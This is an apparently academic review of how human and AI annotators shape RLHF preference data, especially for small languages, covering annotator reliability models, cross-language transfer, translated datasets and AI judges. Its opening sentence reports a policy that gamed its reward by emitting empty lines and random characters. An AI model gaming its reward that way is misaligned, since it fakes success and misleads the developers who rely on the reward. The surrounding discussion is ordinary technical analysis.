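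RLHF also went badly wrong at first, because the policy learned to earn high rewards by writing empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings. Rescaling the rewards stabilised training, but the policy then learned slowly, which may be why the RLHF model scored so close to the model it started from.

### Over-used words in English

After ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that language models overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Some commentators suggested that the words came from the varieties of English spoken by annotators in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often recruit. If so, the annotators' language habits would have carried over into the models.

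In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before instruction and preference training and one from after. Each version continued the opening halves of 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words after training, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that earlier studies had identified as overused, 28 were more common in the trained version. That version had also been through other kinds of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preferences.

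Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, 90% of them in Africa. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained many more of the suspect words. After excluding 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 choices. Participants chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

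Even a 52.4% preference for the wordier style could matter. It corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1, and with λ at 0.1, a policy that started at 50% would choose that style 72% of the time. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made about 19. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but it tests the 52.4% against zero instead of the 50% expected from an even choice. Its implied standard error of about 1.6 percentage points gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, so chance could explain the result.

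"Nuanced" fits the explanation poorly. It had the largest increase of all, yet an abstract containing it won only 46.6% of the time against one without it. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have come to recognise it as a sign of machine writing.

The experiment also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the participants' own variety of English affected their choices. British or American readers might have chosen the same way. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and offer other explanations. Annotators tend to be young, and many of the words were already becoming more common. People who skim unfamiliar text may also take certain words as a sign of quality. Giving the same pairs to readers of the same age in several countries would help separate these explanations.

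Some habits come from the texts that models imitate. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. It also describes a study in which fine-tuning on examples preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO then reduced it. In the same model, example texts may introduce a habit and preference training may then make it dominant.

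### Do tastes spread between languages?

Developers often train one model on many languages together. A small language's annotators might then have less influence on how the model responds in their language, and annotators of larger languages might have more.

A study of political opinions suggests that preferences learned in one language spread easily to others. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used DPO to move two models to the left or right, with only English preference data built from party manifesto statements. They asked the models about political issues in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages.

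These are all large languages, and political opinions may behave differently from tastes in style. Weeber and colleagues expect a language with less training text to be even less likely to differ from English, but they did not test this. They also cite a 2024 study in which Choenni and colleagues found that fine-tuning on several languages together preserved cultural differences better than fine-tuning on one. None of these researchers trained a model on preferences from many languages and then traced the influence of one language's annotators.

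The outcome depends on how much the reward model shares between languages. Suppose the boatbuilder's language supplies 2% of the preference pairs, and annotators in the other languages pick formal answers 62% of the time. If the reward model learns one weight for formality across all languages, the boatbuilder's labels barely change it. With λ at 0.1, a policy that started at 50% would then use formal address about 99% of the time, even in the boatbuilder's language. If the reward model learns a separate weight for each language, the policy would almost always use the familiar form in the boatbuilder's language, because that weight would be based only on the boatbuilder's preferences.

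## What can statistical models of individual annotators recover?

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can fit a model with separate parameters for each annotator. Given enough labels, the model can recover what each annotator prefers and sometimes how carefully each one works. Recovering how widely speakers in the community differ is much harder, because it requires labels from many people.

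### Error rates without an answer key

The oldest of these models comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated individual observers' error rates without knowing the true answers. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

Applied to preference pairs, the model assumes that each pair has a truly better answer, t. Annotator j gives label k with probability Cⱼ(t, k), and πₜ is the share of pairs for which t is the better answer. The probability of all the labels on pair i is then

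P(labels on pair i) = Σₜ πₜ × Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is annotator j's label. Dawid and Skene fitted the model with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the error rates. They called it "slow but sure".

Suppose the teacher, the nurse and the boatbuilder label 20 pairs in which one answer has the wrong case endings, so the other is better. For simplicity, each annotator has a single accuracy, and the better answer comes first in half the pairs.

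| Labels | Number of pairs | Chance that the majority is right, after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 | 99.5% |
| Only the nurse disagrees | 6 | 97.2% |
| Only the teacher disagrees | 2 | 70% |
| Only the boatbuilder disagrees | 2 | 70% |

The algorithm can start by taking the majority's choice as correct. The teacher and the boatbuilder each match it on 18 pairs, for an accuracy of 0.9, and the nurse matches it on 14, for 0.7. These accuracies give the chances in the last column. When only the nurse disagrees, the majority is right with relative weight 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.243 and wrong with weight 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.007, so it has a 97.2% chance of being right. When only the teacher disagrees, the weights are 0.063 and 0.027, so the chance is 70%.

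The algorithm completes the pass by recalculating the accuracies, giving partial credit for uncertain pairs. The teacher's and the boatbuilder's accuracies each fall to 0.889, and the nurse's falls to 0.646. After more passes, the first two settle at 0.887 and the nurse's at 0.629.

With only two annotators this would fail, because their agreement cannot show which of them is more accurate. The teacher and the boatbuilder agree on 16 of the 20 pairs, or 80%. They would agree that often if each were right 88.7% of the time, but also if either were always right and the other were right 80% of the time.

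A third annotator supplies the missing information. If two people with accuracies q₁ and q₂ make mistakes independently, and agree on a share a of pairs, then

2a − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

Three annotators form three such pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. The left-hand side is 0.6 for the pair of teacher and boatbuilder, and 0.2 for each of the two pairs that include the nurse. For the teacher, (2q − 1)² = 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.6, so q is 0.887.

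Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, apply the same count to observers whose error rates differ between positive and negative cases. With two observers, the model has five unknowns, but the data provide only three independent quantities. With three observers, there are seven of each, which is just enough to fit the model but leaves nothing to test its assumptions. A fourth observer leaves six quantities for testing them.

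### Three radiologists

The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed, and this is the assumption that most needs testing. If the teacher and the nurse learned the same false rule at school, the model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and counts the boatbuilder's correct labels as errors.

Walter and Irwig's example has this ambiguity. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. By the model's estimates, the second reader missed 36% of true cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the others, and raised more false alarms. Walter and Irwig note that this reader may have been less accurate or may have used different criteria. The other two may also have shared some errors.

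Even the size of the difference is uncertain. The second reader's 36% has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 69%. There were many X-rays, but only about 5% of the men had the condition, which leaves roughly 90 cases for estimating how often each reader misses it.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to preference data for language models. It used three labels, one for each answer and one for a tie, and estimated a reliability score for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators. The average score was 0.65. Scores below 0.4 came mainly from people who had labelled very few pairs, so they reflect a lack of data more than poor work.

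Huang and colleagues then used DPO, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also classed 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and left them out of training. Careful people may have different preferences on some of those pairs.

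They also applied the method to HelpSteer2, which does not identify its annotators. They treated the first score listed for each answer as one annotator's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. The reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but each is for a position in the list, and there is no evidence that the same person filled that position each time.

A small project therefore needs at least three annotators who label many of the same pairs. The Dawid–Skene model estimates annotators' error rates from how often they agree on the same items, so it can't estimate them if each pair has only one label, as most pairs did for InstructGPT.

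### A reliability factor in the Bradley–Terry model

The Dawid–Skene model ignores how close two answers are in quality. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined its idea with the Bradley–Terry model. In their version, Crowd-BT, annotator j has a reliability ηⱼ between 0 and 1:

P(j prefers A to B) = ηⱼ σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − ηⱼ) σ(r(B) − r(A))

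An annotator with reliability η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with η = 0.5 picks at random, and one with η = 0 systematically prefers the worse answer. The nurse, who guesses on three pairs out of four, has an η of 0.625. Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternating between estimating the rewards with the reliabilities fixed and estimating the reliabilities with the rewards fixed. They also use the estimates to choose which annotator to ask next.

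More recent work on reward learning usually multiplies the reward difference by a factor βⱼ instead:

P(j prefers A to B) = σ(βⱼ (r(A) − r(B)))

The two versions describe different kinds of unreliability. In Crowd-BT, the nurse picks the worse answer 37.5% of the time even when the better one is obvious, as someone who isn't reading would. With a positive β, errors become rare as the gap between the answers grows, which fits an attentive person who has trouble with fine distinctions.

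The data determine only the product of β and the reward difference, so doubling every reward and halving every β leaves the predictions unchanged. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the scale of the rewards during fitting, which uses a form of EM. With a single annotator, β has no separate meaning. With two, the model can be used to estimate whose choices are more consistent. But if the two want opposite things, the model cannot be used to determine which one to trust, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves the predictions unchanged.

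Crowd-BT has the same symmetry, and Chen and colleagues' simulations show its effect. They simulated 100 annotators, 100 items with known scores and 4,000 labels. When annotators were right two-thirds of the time on average, Crowd-BT ordered 87% of item pairs correctly, against 80% for the ordinary model. When average accuracy was only one-third, Crowd-BT, which started by assuming that every annotator was reliable, ordered just 11% correctly, nearly reversing the ranking. First checking each annotator against five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

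Gains on real data are smaller. Chen and colleagues had 624 people compare the reading difficulty of texts, with at most 40 judgements each. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of text pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Shejole and colleagues tested several methods on a larger dataset, in which 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older. Their method raised accuracy from 79.0% to 79.2%. It helped far more when they added artificial spammers, bringing these to 44% of the pool. Handling spammers matters for anonymous paid work, but a project with three volunteers it knows by name probably has few of them.

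Each task also has a correct answer, either the person's age or the text's official reading level. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes a fully reliable annotator in this family of models as one who considers each pair carefully, and explains disagreement between such annotators by the intrinsic ambiguity of some pairs. The model has no term for differences in what careful annotators prefer.

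### Careless or different?

If the answers differ only in formality, the Dawid–Skene model can give a misleading result. The teacher picks the formal answer 90% of the time, the nurse 60% and the boatbuilder 20%. The three equations for their pairwise agreement then have two solutions. In one, the formal answer is always right and the annotators' accuracies are 90%, 60% and 20%. In the other, the informal answer is always right and the accuracies are 10%, 40% and 80%. Both fit the labels equally well. Developers usually choose the solution in which annotators do better than chance on average, which here means treating the boatbuilder as wrong most of the time. If a second island speaker replaced the nurse, the same rule would mean treating the teacher as wrong most of the time.

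A single β cannot represent an annotator who agrees with the others about one thing and disagrees about another. Suppose half the pairs differ in grammatical correctness and half in formality, and the correct and the formal answers each have rewards 2.20 higher than their alternatives.

| Annotator | Picks the correct answer | Picks the formal answer | Picks the higher-reward answer overall | Fitted β |
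|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Nurse | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Boatbuilder | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0.09 |

The model gives the boatbuilder, who labels carefully, half the reliability factor β of a nurse who mostly guesses. A label's information about the rewards depends on β squared, so on close pairs each of the boatbuilder's labels counts less than a hundredth as much as one of the teacher's. The model therefore largely discards good evidence about grammar because of a disagreement about politeness.

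Repeated labels can separate the two cases, as they did for the nurse and the boatbuilder earlier. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes splitting the variance of rewards into a part due to people's inconsistency and a part due to consistent differences between people. A project could then give less weight to inconsistent annotators without penalising unusual ones.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who provide evidence about some fact from annotators who have authority to decide, as representatives of a wider population. Reliability models assume that annotators provide evidence. This suits spelling and factual accuracy, but if a community's speakers have the authority to decide how a machine should address them, a speaker who dislikes the polite "you" isn't making an error. The paper recommends treating such dimensions separately, which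 here would mean estimating reliability only on pairs that differ in correctness.

### Partial pooling

Hierarchical models represent differences in taste directly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* shows that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model follows from assuming that annotators' biases are independent random draws with a common scale. A hierarchical model instead holds each annotator's bias fixed across labels. As before, annotator j's weight for formality is wⱼ = μ + bⱼ. The model assumes that the idiosyncrasies bⱼ are normally distributed with variance τ², and that j picks the more formal of two answers with probability σ(wⱼ × the difference in formality). Statistical software can estimate μ, τ and all the weights together.

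The model has two sources of information about an annotator. The annotator's own m labels give an estimate of wⱼ with variance σ²/m. The group average gives a guess that is off by τ² on average, in squared terms. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives

estimate of wⱼ = μ + B × (own estimate − μ),  where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m)

B is the shrinkage weight, the share of an annotator's apparent difference from the average that the model keeps. If μ is 0.3, τ is 0.5, σ² is 4, and the estimate from an annotator's 16 labels alone is a weight of 1.5, then B is one half and the model's estimate is 0.9. This compromise between treating all annotators alike and treating each one separately is called partial pooling.

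| Labels from the annotator | B if τ = 0.05 | B if τ = 0.5 | B if τ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 20% | 76% |
| 16 | 1% | 50% | 93% |
| 100 | 6% | 86% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 56% | 99% | 99.9% |

The last column roughly matches the spread among the teacher, the nurse and the boatbuilder. When people differ that much, even four labels from one person are more informative about that person than the group average is.

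Reliability factors need similar treatment when labels are scarce. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand emotion, estimates its annotators' reliability with a prior centred on 0.83. An annotator with only a few labels therefore gets a score near 0.83 instead of an extreme one. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of mental-health questions annotated by clinicians, similarly uses a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model to avoid overfitting each question.

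If everyone gives the same number of labels, shrinkage leaves the average of the estimates unchanged, so it cannot make up for missing people. It does help when a few people supply most of the labels. In the earlier example, 14 volunteers gave 100 labels each and one gave 2,000, so the most active volunteer has 59% of the influence on the average when labels are pooled. A hierarchical model gives a person with m labels influence proportional to 1/(τ² + σ²/m). With τ at 0.5, the most active volunteer's share drops to 8%, and the standard error for the community's weight falls from about 0.30 to 0.14.

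The developer still has to decide which average to report. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference as the average of its members' chances of choosing an answer. For the teacher, nurse and boatbuilder, that is 57%. A hierarchical model's μ is an average of weights. Their average weight is 0.41, which corresponds to 60%. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of what to estimate as a central problem for statisticians working on RLHF. The options include an average, a separate estimate for each subgroup and a personal estimate for each user.

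### Consensus plus personal taste

Formality is only one of many things on which speakers may differ. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, developed a model that estimates a consensus and several dimensions of personal taste at once. The value of item a to person j is

f(a, j) = t(a) + Σ_c v_c(a) × w_c(j)

Here t(a) is the consensus value. Each c is a dimension of taste, v_c(a) is how item a scores on it, and w_c(j) is how much person j likes it. For example, if c is formality, the teacher's w is positive and the boatbuilder's is negative. The model infers the dimensions from the labels, so the researchers do not name them in advance.

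Priors pull all of these quantities towards zero, so a dimension that the labels don't support shrinks away. The model also uses features of the text, so it can predict preferences for answers that nobody has judged. Simpson and Gurevych fit it by variational inference, which searches for a simple approximation to the full range of plausible values. Each step needs only a random sample of the labels, so the method can handle large datasets.

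"Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds" criticises Crowd-BT and similar methods for treating all differences between people as labelling errors. Its model predicted preferences better than the previous best method on a dataset in which people chose the more convincing of two arguments. The paper also reports that modelling personal tastes improved predictions of the consensus. But that dataset had about 1,440 people with roughly 11 labels each, and even the paper's simulations used 25 people. A small language usually has many labels from each of very few people.

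Newer reward models use the same idea with a language model's internal features. Liu and colleagues describe one form:

P(j prefers A to B) = σ( vⱼᵀ Θ [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)] )

In this formula, φ(x, A) is the list of numbers that the language model uses to represent prompt x and answer A, vⱼ describes the annotator, and Θ is a matrix learned from everyone's labels. In a model such as LLaMA 7B, the list has 4,096 numbers, and a few dozen comparisons are far too few to learn a separate weight for each. Developers therefore give Θ a low rank, so annotators can differ in only a few directions. If the rank is five, five numbers are enough to describe a new person's tastes once Θ is known.

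In theory, this makes it possible to learn a new person's preferences from few comparisons. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring Users' Preferences from Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the number of comparisons needed to recover a new person's ranking of m items grows in proportion to r log m, where r is the rank. Doubling the number of items therefore adds only a fixed number of comparisons.

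In the studies described earlier, Movva and colleagues' personal weights (2025) helped predict people's choices, but Raj's personal formulas (2026) did not.

The model can place a new annotator from a few comparisons only if it has already learned the right directions of variation from other people. Three annotators' differences from their own average can span at most two directions. If a fourth speaker is unusual in some other way, such as disliking loanwords that the first three accept, the model has no dimension for that dislike, and a few comparisons won't reveal it.

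### Why labels per annotator matter so much for individuals

*Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024), a large study, seems to suggest that small pools are not much of a problem. It compared ways of predicting what individual annotators would say about hate speech, emotions and social conduct, using datasets with between 3 and 2,500 annotators. The most successful simple method adds a code for the annotator to the text, and the model learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each code.

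The researchers ran about 3,000 trials on subsets of seven datasets, varying the number of annotators and the number of labels from each. They measured how much an annotator-specific model improved on one given only the text. In subsets with 18 or fewer annotators, the improvement correlated at 0.42 with the number of labels per annotator but only 0.16 with the number of annotators. When they held the number of annotators fixed, the correlation with labels per annotator was 0.47. On most datasets, the improvement levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per person.

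This is consistent with the need for more people. Sarumi and colleagues used the same annotators for training and testing, so the models predicted the choices of people whose labels were in the training data. In the hierarchical model, that means estimating μ + bⱼ for a known annotator j, and the error shrinks as j gives more labels. Learning about the community means estimating μ, which requires more people.

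In the running example with three annotators and 2,000 labels each, the standard error is 0.045 for each annotator's own weight, compared with 0.29 for the community's average. The levelling-off also fits the shrinkage formula, in which an annotator's first 200 labels already bring B to 93% when τ is 0.5.

One of the seven datasets resembles a small language's situation, with three people (a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man) labelling 943 Arabic tweets for sexism. Annotator codes raised the score for predicting individual labels only from 61.7 to 62.1 out of 100, and lowered the score for predicting the majority's label from 65.3 to 62.1. In a six-person dataset about Brexit, the codes raised the individual score from 68.6 to 77.6 but slightly lowered the majority score, so a model can get much better at predicting individual annotators' labels without getting better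 at predicting the majority's.

### Estimating τ from three people

Partial pooling needs a value for τ, and so does any statement about how far the pool's average may be from the community's. The obvious estimate is the standard deviation of the annotators' weights. If tastes follow a normal curve and each annotator has given so many labels that their own weight is almost exact, the 95% interval for τ depends only on the number of people:

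| Annotators | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 1.3 |

If three annotators' weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation across the population of annotators, τ, could be anywhere from 0.26 to 3.1. For someone with 16 labels, the shrinkage estimate would then put between 21% and 98% of the weight on that person's own labels and the rest on the group average, so the data give little indication of which to trust more.

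The usual estimate of τ² takes the observed variance between annotators and subtracts σ²/m, the part expected from chance. The result can be negative, especially when each person gives few labels, and most software then sets τ to zero, which treats everyone as having the same taste. When the true τ is 0.5 and three annotators give 16 labels each, this happens in 39% of projects. The figure is 13% if the three give 100 labels each, and less than 1% if 40 annotators give 16 labels each.

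A Bayesian model avoids the zero by giving τ a prior, a range of values the developer considers plausible before seeing the labels. With three annotators, the result depends heavily on this range, so two developers with the same data and different priors may report very different uncertainty about the community. Cultural consensus theory, an anthropological approach to estimating a group's shared answers, also has to separate shared knowledge from individual differences.

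### Borrowing τ from larger languages

A developer can base the prior on evidence from languages with many annotators. If language ℓ has its own between-annotator standard deviation τ_ℓ, one simple model is

ln τ_ℓ is normally distributed with mean ln τ₀ and standard deviation ω

The developer uses data from the large languages to estimate τ₀, the typical value, and ω, the extent to which languages differ. Data from the small language's own annotators then changes the result slightly. The developer borrows only an estimate of how much speakers tend to disagree, so the small language can still have its own average preference.

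Borrowing can more than halve the width of the interval. Suppose that several large languages all have values close to 0.5, so that ω is nearly zero. With three annotators and 6,000 labels, an estimate of 0.3 for the community's weight then has a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.87, compared with −0.95 to 1.55 without borrowing. The narrower interval still includes zero.

The gain is smaller if languages differ more. With ω at 0.5, a new language's τ could lie between 0.19 and 1.3. Estimating ω also requires several large languages. With five of them, the interval for ω would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, for the same reason that five annotators give a poor estimate of τ.

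The method assumes that the small language is like a random draw from the same population as the large languages. Speakers of a language without a widely taught standard may differ much more about style than speakers of French or Indonesian do. English has no polite "you", so English data cannot show how much people differ over it. If a company screens annotators for agreement, or a filter like HelpSteer3-Preference's removes the pairs on which they disagree, τ in the large languages will look too small.

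Underestimating τ makes the interval too narrow. If the true τ in the small language is 1 rather than the borrowed 0.5, the 95% interval contains the community's weight only 67% of the time.

Labels from three annotators can show that a borrowed value of τ is far too low. The weights of the teacher, the nurse and the boatbuilder have a standard deviation of 1.8, which would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 pools of three if τ were 0.5. A smaller mismatch is easy to miss. If τ were 1, 22% of pools of three would still have a standard deviation of 0.5 or less, and their labels would seem to confirm the borrowed value of 0.5.

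## Can other languages or AI judges stand in for missing annotators?

A developer who cannot find more speakers can borrow preference judgments as well as an estimate of how much speakers differ. The developer can translate preference data from a larger language, score answers in the small language with a reward model trained on larger ones, or get new labels from an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. These substitutes are cheap and can produce as many labels as the developer wants, but the labels reflect preferences other than those of the language's speakers.

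The formulas for human annotators also let us compare them with a substitute. Suppose a substitute's weight for a feature such as formality differs from the community's average by δ. More labels from the substitute do not reduce that error. The average of J randomly chosen speakers, with plenty of labels each, is typically off by τ/√J. If τ is 0.5, a substitute is more accurate than one speaker when δ is below 0.5, than three speakers when it is below 0.29, and than ten when it is below 0.16. The substitute's error may be close to zero for spelling but large for forms of address, so the same substitute can be good enough for one feature and not for another.

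### Translated preferences in Basque

Basque had no preference dataset in 2024, so Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, machine-translated an English one called UltraFeedback into 61,135 Basque preference pairs. GPT-4, rather than human annotators, had scored the original answers, which came from various language models, on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The preferences in the Basque data are therefore GPT-4's judgements of English text.

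Corral and colleagues used the pairs for DPO on two models. One was the standard chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The other was a version they had already adapted with about 520 million words of Basque and with translated example answers. A native speaker then graded answers to 100 instructions.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to Basque, before DPO | 23 | 41 | 36 |
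| Adapted to Basque, after DPO | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| Standard Llama 3.1, before DPO | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Standard Llama 3.1, after DPO | 2 | 25 | 73 |

They conclude that translated preferences are viable for a model that already handles Basque, but the evidence is thin. The adapted model answered the same instructions with and without DPO, and DPO raised the number of correct answers by seven. That gain is statistically significant only if DPO spoiled at most one of the 23 answers that were correct before, and the totals don't show how many it spoiled. The speaker also graded only whether each answer followed the instruction without false information, not whether its tone suited a Basque reader.

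Translating preference data from English can remove information that a reward model for a small language needs. English has no polite "you", so the translation system has to choose a form. Even if it chooses different forms for the two answers in a pair, the label records only which English answer GPT-4 rated higher. That answer may even be the clumsier one after translation.

### Training on 23 languages

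A model that learns from translated text may start to write like a translation. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, designed their preference pairs to discourage this. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages and collected two answers to each. One was written in English by a Cohere model and then machine-translated. The other was written directly in the target language by a stronger Cohere model. Cohere's reward model then chose the better answer, rejecting the translated one 91% of the time. Most labels in these languages therefore recorded little more than which answer was a translation.

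The researchers used the pairs to train Aya 23, a model that already covered all 23 languages. After reinforcement learning on English pairs alone, the trained model beat the original in 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3%, with the rest tied. When they spread the same number of prompts over five languages, it won 54.9% and lost 35.5% in the 18 languages left out of the training. The gains with DPO were much smaller.

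Preference training therefore transfers between languages, at least as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, which evaluated every comparison. GPT-4 Turbo and Cohere's reward model agreed on 84.4% of pairs in Turkish, 91.0% in Portuguese and 87.3% on average. Speakers might disagree with both models, but the study did not collect their judgements. The main test also avoided questions about particular cultures or places, so it was unlikely to detect imported norms. Norms may well transfer as easily as helpfulness does, since political opinions spread from English preference data to four other languages in the experiment by Weeber and colleagues.

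The 23 languages cover about half of the world's population, and Aya 23 had already been trained on all of them. A language that a model has barely been trained on is a harder case.

### Where RELIC's Bodo labels came from

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two open reward models on four Indian languages: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. In many tests, the models did little better than chance. For example, when a user asked how to hotwire a car, one model scored the harmful Bodo answer higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64), although it ranked the English and Hindi versions correctly.

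RELIC leaves the reward model's weights unchanged and shows it up to eight labelled examples before it scores an answer. A search model chooses these examples from related larger languages. For Bodo, RELIC trains the search model on 1,000 Bodo answers labelled good or bad. For each answer, it tries many pairs of one good and one bad example from the larger language, finds the pair that moves the reward model's score furthest in the right direction, and trains the search model to rank that pair first.

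The table gives the accuracy of the smaller reward model on WebGPT, a dataset of comparisons between answers to factual questions.

| Language | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with RELIC |
|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.61% | 67.42% |
| Santali | 53.27% | 61.65% |
| Manipuri | 46.51% | 59.74% |
| Odia | 54.81% | 65.32% |

The gain of 12.81 percentage points in Bodo is a gain in agreement with choices people made between English answers, not with the preferences of Bodo speakers. All the labels came from WebGPT and two other English datasets. Ghosal and colleagues machine-translated the prompts and answers, checked the translations manually and kept the English labels. (The paper names the version of the translation system that translates Indian languages into English, probably by mistake.) If Bodo speakers preferred the other answer, a reward model that agreed with them would lose accuracy.

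The result does show that the reward model can interpret Bodo text better when it has examples to compare. This is useful because a reward model must be able to tell two answers apart to apply anyone's preferences. The model still gets between a third and two-fifths of these pairs wrong.

A project could replace the translated labels with labels from speakers of the language. RELIC needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, which is quicker to give than a comparison of two long answers. But if one person labelled all 1,000 answers, the search model would learn to choose examples that suit that person's taste.

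### Irish answers written to be rejected

*Qomhrá* (McInerney, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes an Irish and English language model of the same name, built by researchers in Dublin, Cork and Belfast. To get preference pairs without human labelling, the researchers had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro translate 1,000 English questions into Irish and write two Irish versions of each answer. One version had to be natural and fluent, and the other "unhelpful, not idiomatic, inaccurate, awkward". They treated the fluent version as the preferred one.

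In the 2025 version of *Qomhrá*, one native speaker checked a sample of 91 pairs and chose the intended answer in 90, for a kappa of 0.978. The version published in March 2026 keeps the kappa but omits the number of pairs. It adds that the speaker's dialect is Ulster Irish, so nobody represented the other two main dialects.

If the 91 pairs were a random sample, the speaker would probably agree with more than 94% of the whole set. However, any competent reader should prefer a fluent answer to one made deliberately bad, and McInerney and colleagues attribute the agreement to this contrast. The pairs may teach a reward model to reject clumsy Irish, but they don't show which of two good answers speakers prefer. The standard for good, natural Irish also comes from Gemini. The researchers made the pairs for future training, so there are no results yet from a model trained on them.

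Synthetic preference data can also be made from real labels. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) enlarge a small dataset without writing new text, by slightly altering the lists of numbers that represent answers inside a language model. They prove that the altered pairs approximately keep the original order of preference. The larger dataset has more preference pairs, but its labels still come from the same annotators.

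### A native speaker, a learner and three AI judges

Judging ordinary Irish answers proved much harder than spotting deliberately bad ones. To choose a model for the Irish data, McInerney and colleagues had six models write questions and answers based on Irish texts. The native speaker and a learner made 120 comparisons each, while three AI judges, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, assessed all 600 samples. The researchers then ranked the six models using the Bradley–Terry model.

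| Model | Native speaker's rank | Learner's rank | AI judges' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The native speaker and the learner agreed on the best model, but the correlation between their overall rankings was −0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between the native speaker's rankings and the AI judges' rankings was 0.09.

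Learners would be convenient annotators. In Ireland's 2022 census, about 1.87 million people said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 spoke it daily outside education. These rankings come from one learner and one native speaker, so they cannot show whether learners in general are suitable. Each person also compared each pair of models only about eight times in 120 comparisons, so chance could easily have changed the order of models of similar quality.

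All three AI judges ranked a GPT model first. McInerney and colleagues suggest that the judges may favour a style that was common in their training data. If so, adding more AI judges would not help, just as an ensemble of reward models does not remove a preference that all its members share.

Machine-translated data can also weaken a model's command of the language. After the team fine-tuned Qomhrá on translated instructions and answers, the model was better at stopping once it had answered a question. But its score for translating English into Irish fell from 21.75 to 7.71 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

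### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

An AI judge does not have to replace speakers completely. If speakers label a random sample of the same pairs, a developer can measure the judge's average error and remove it. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

estimate = AI average over all pairs + average of (human label − AI label) over the pairs people labelled

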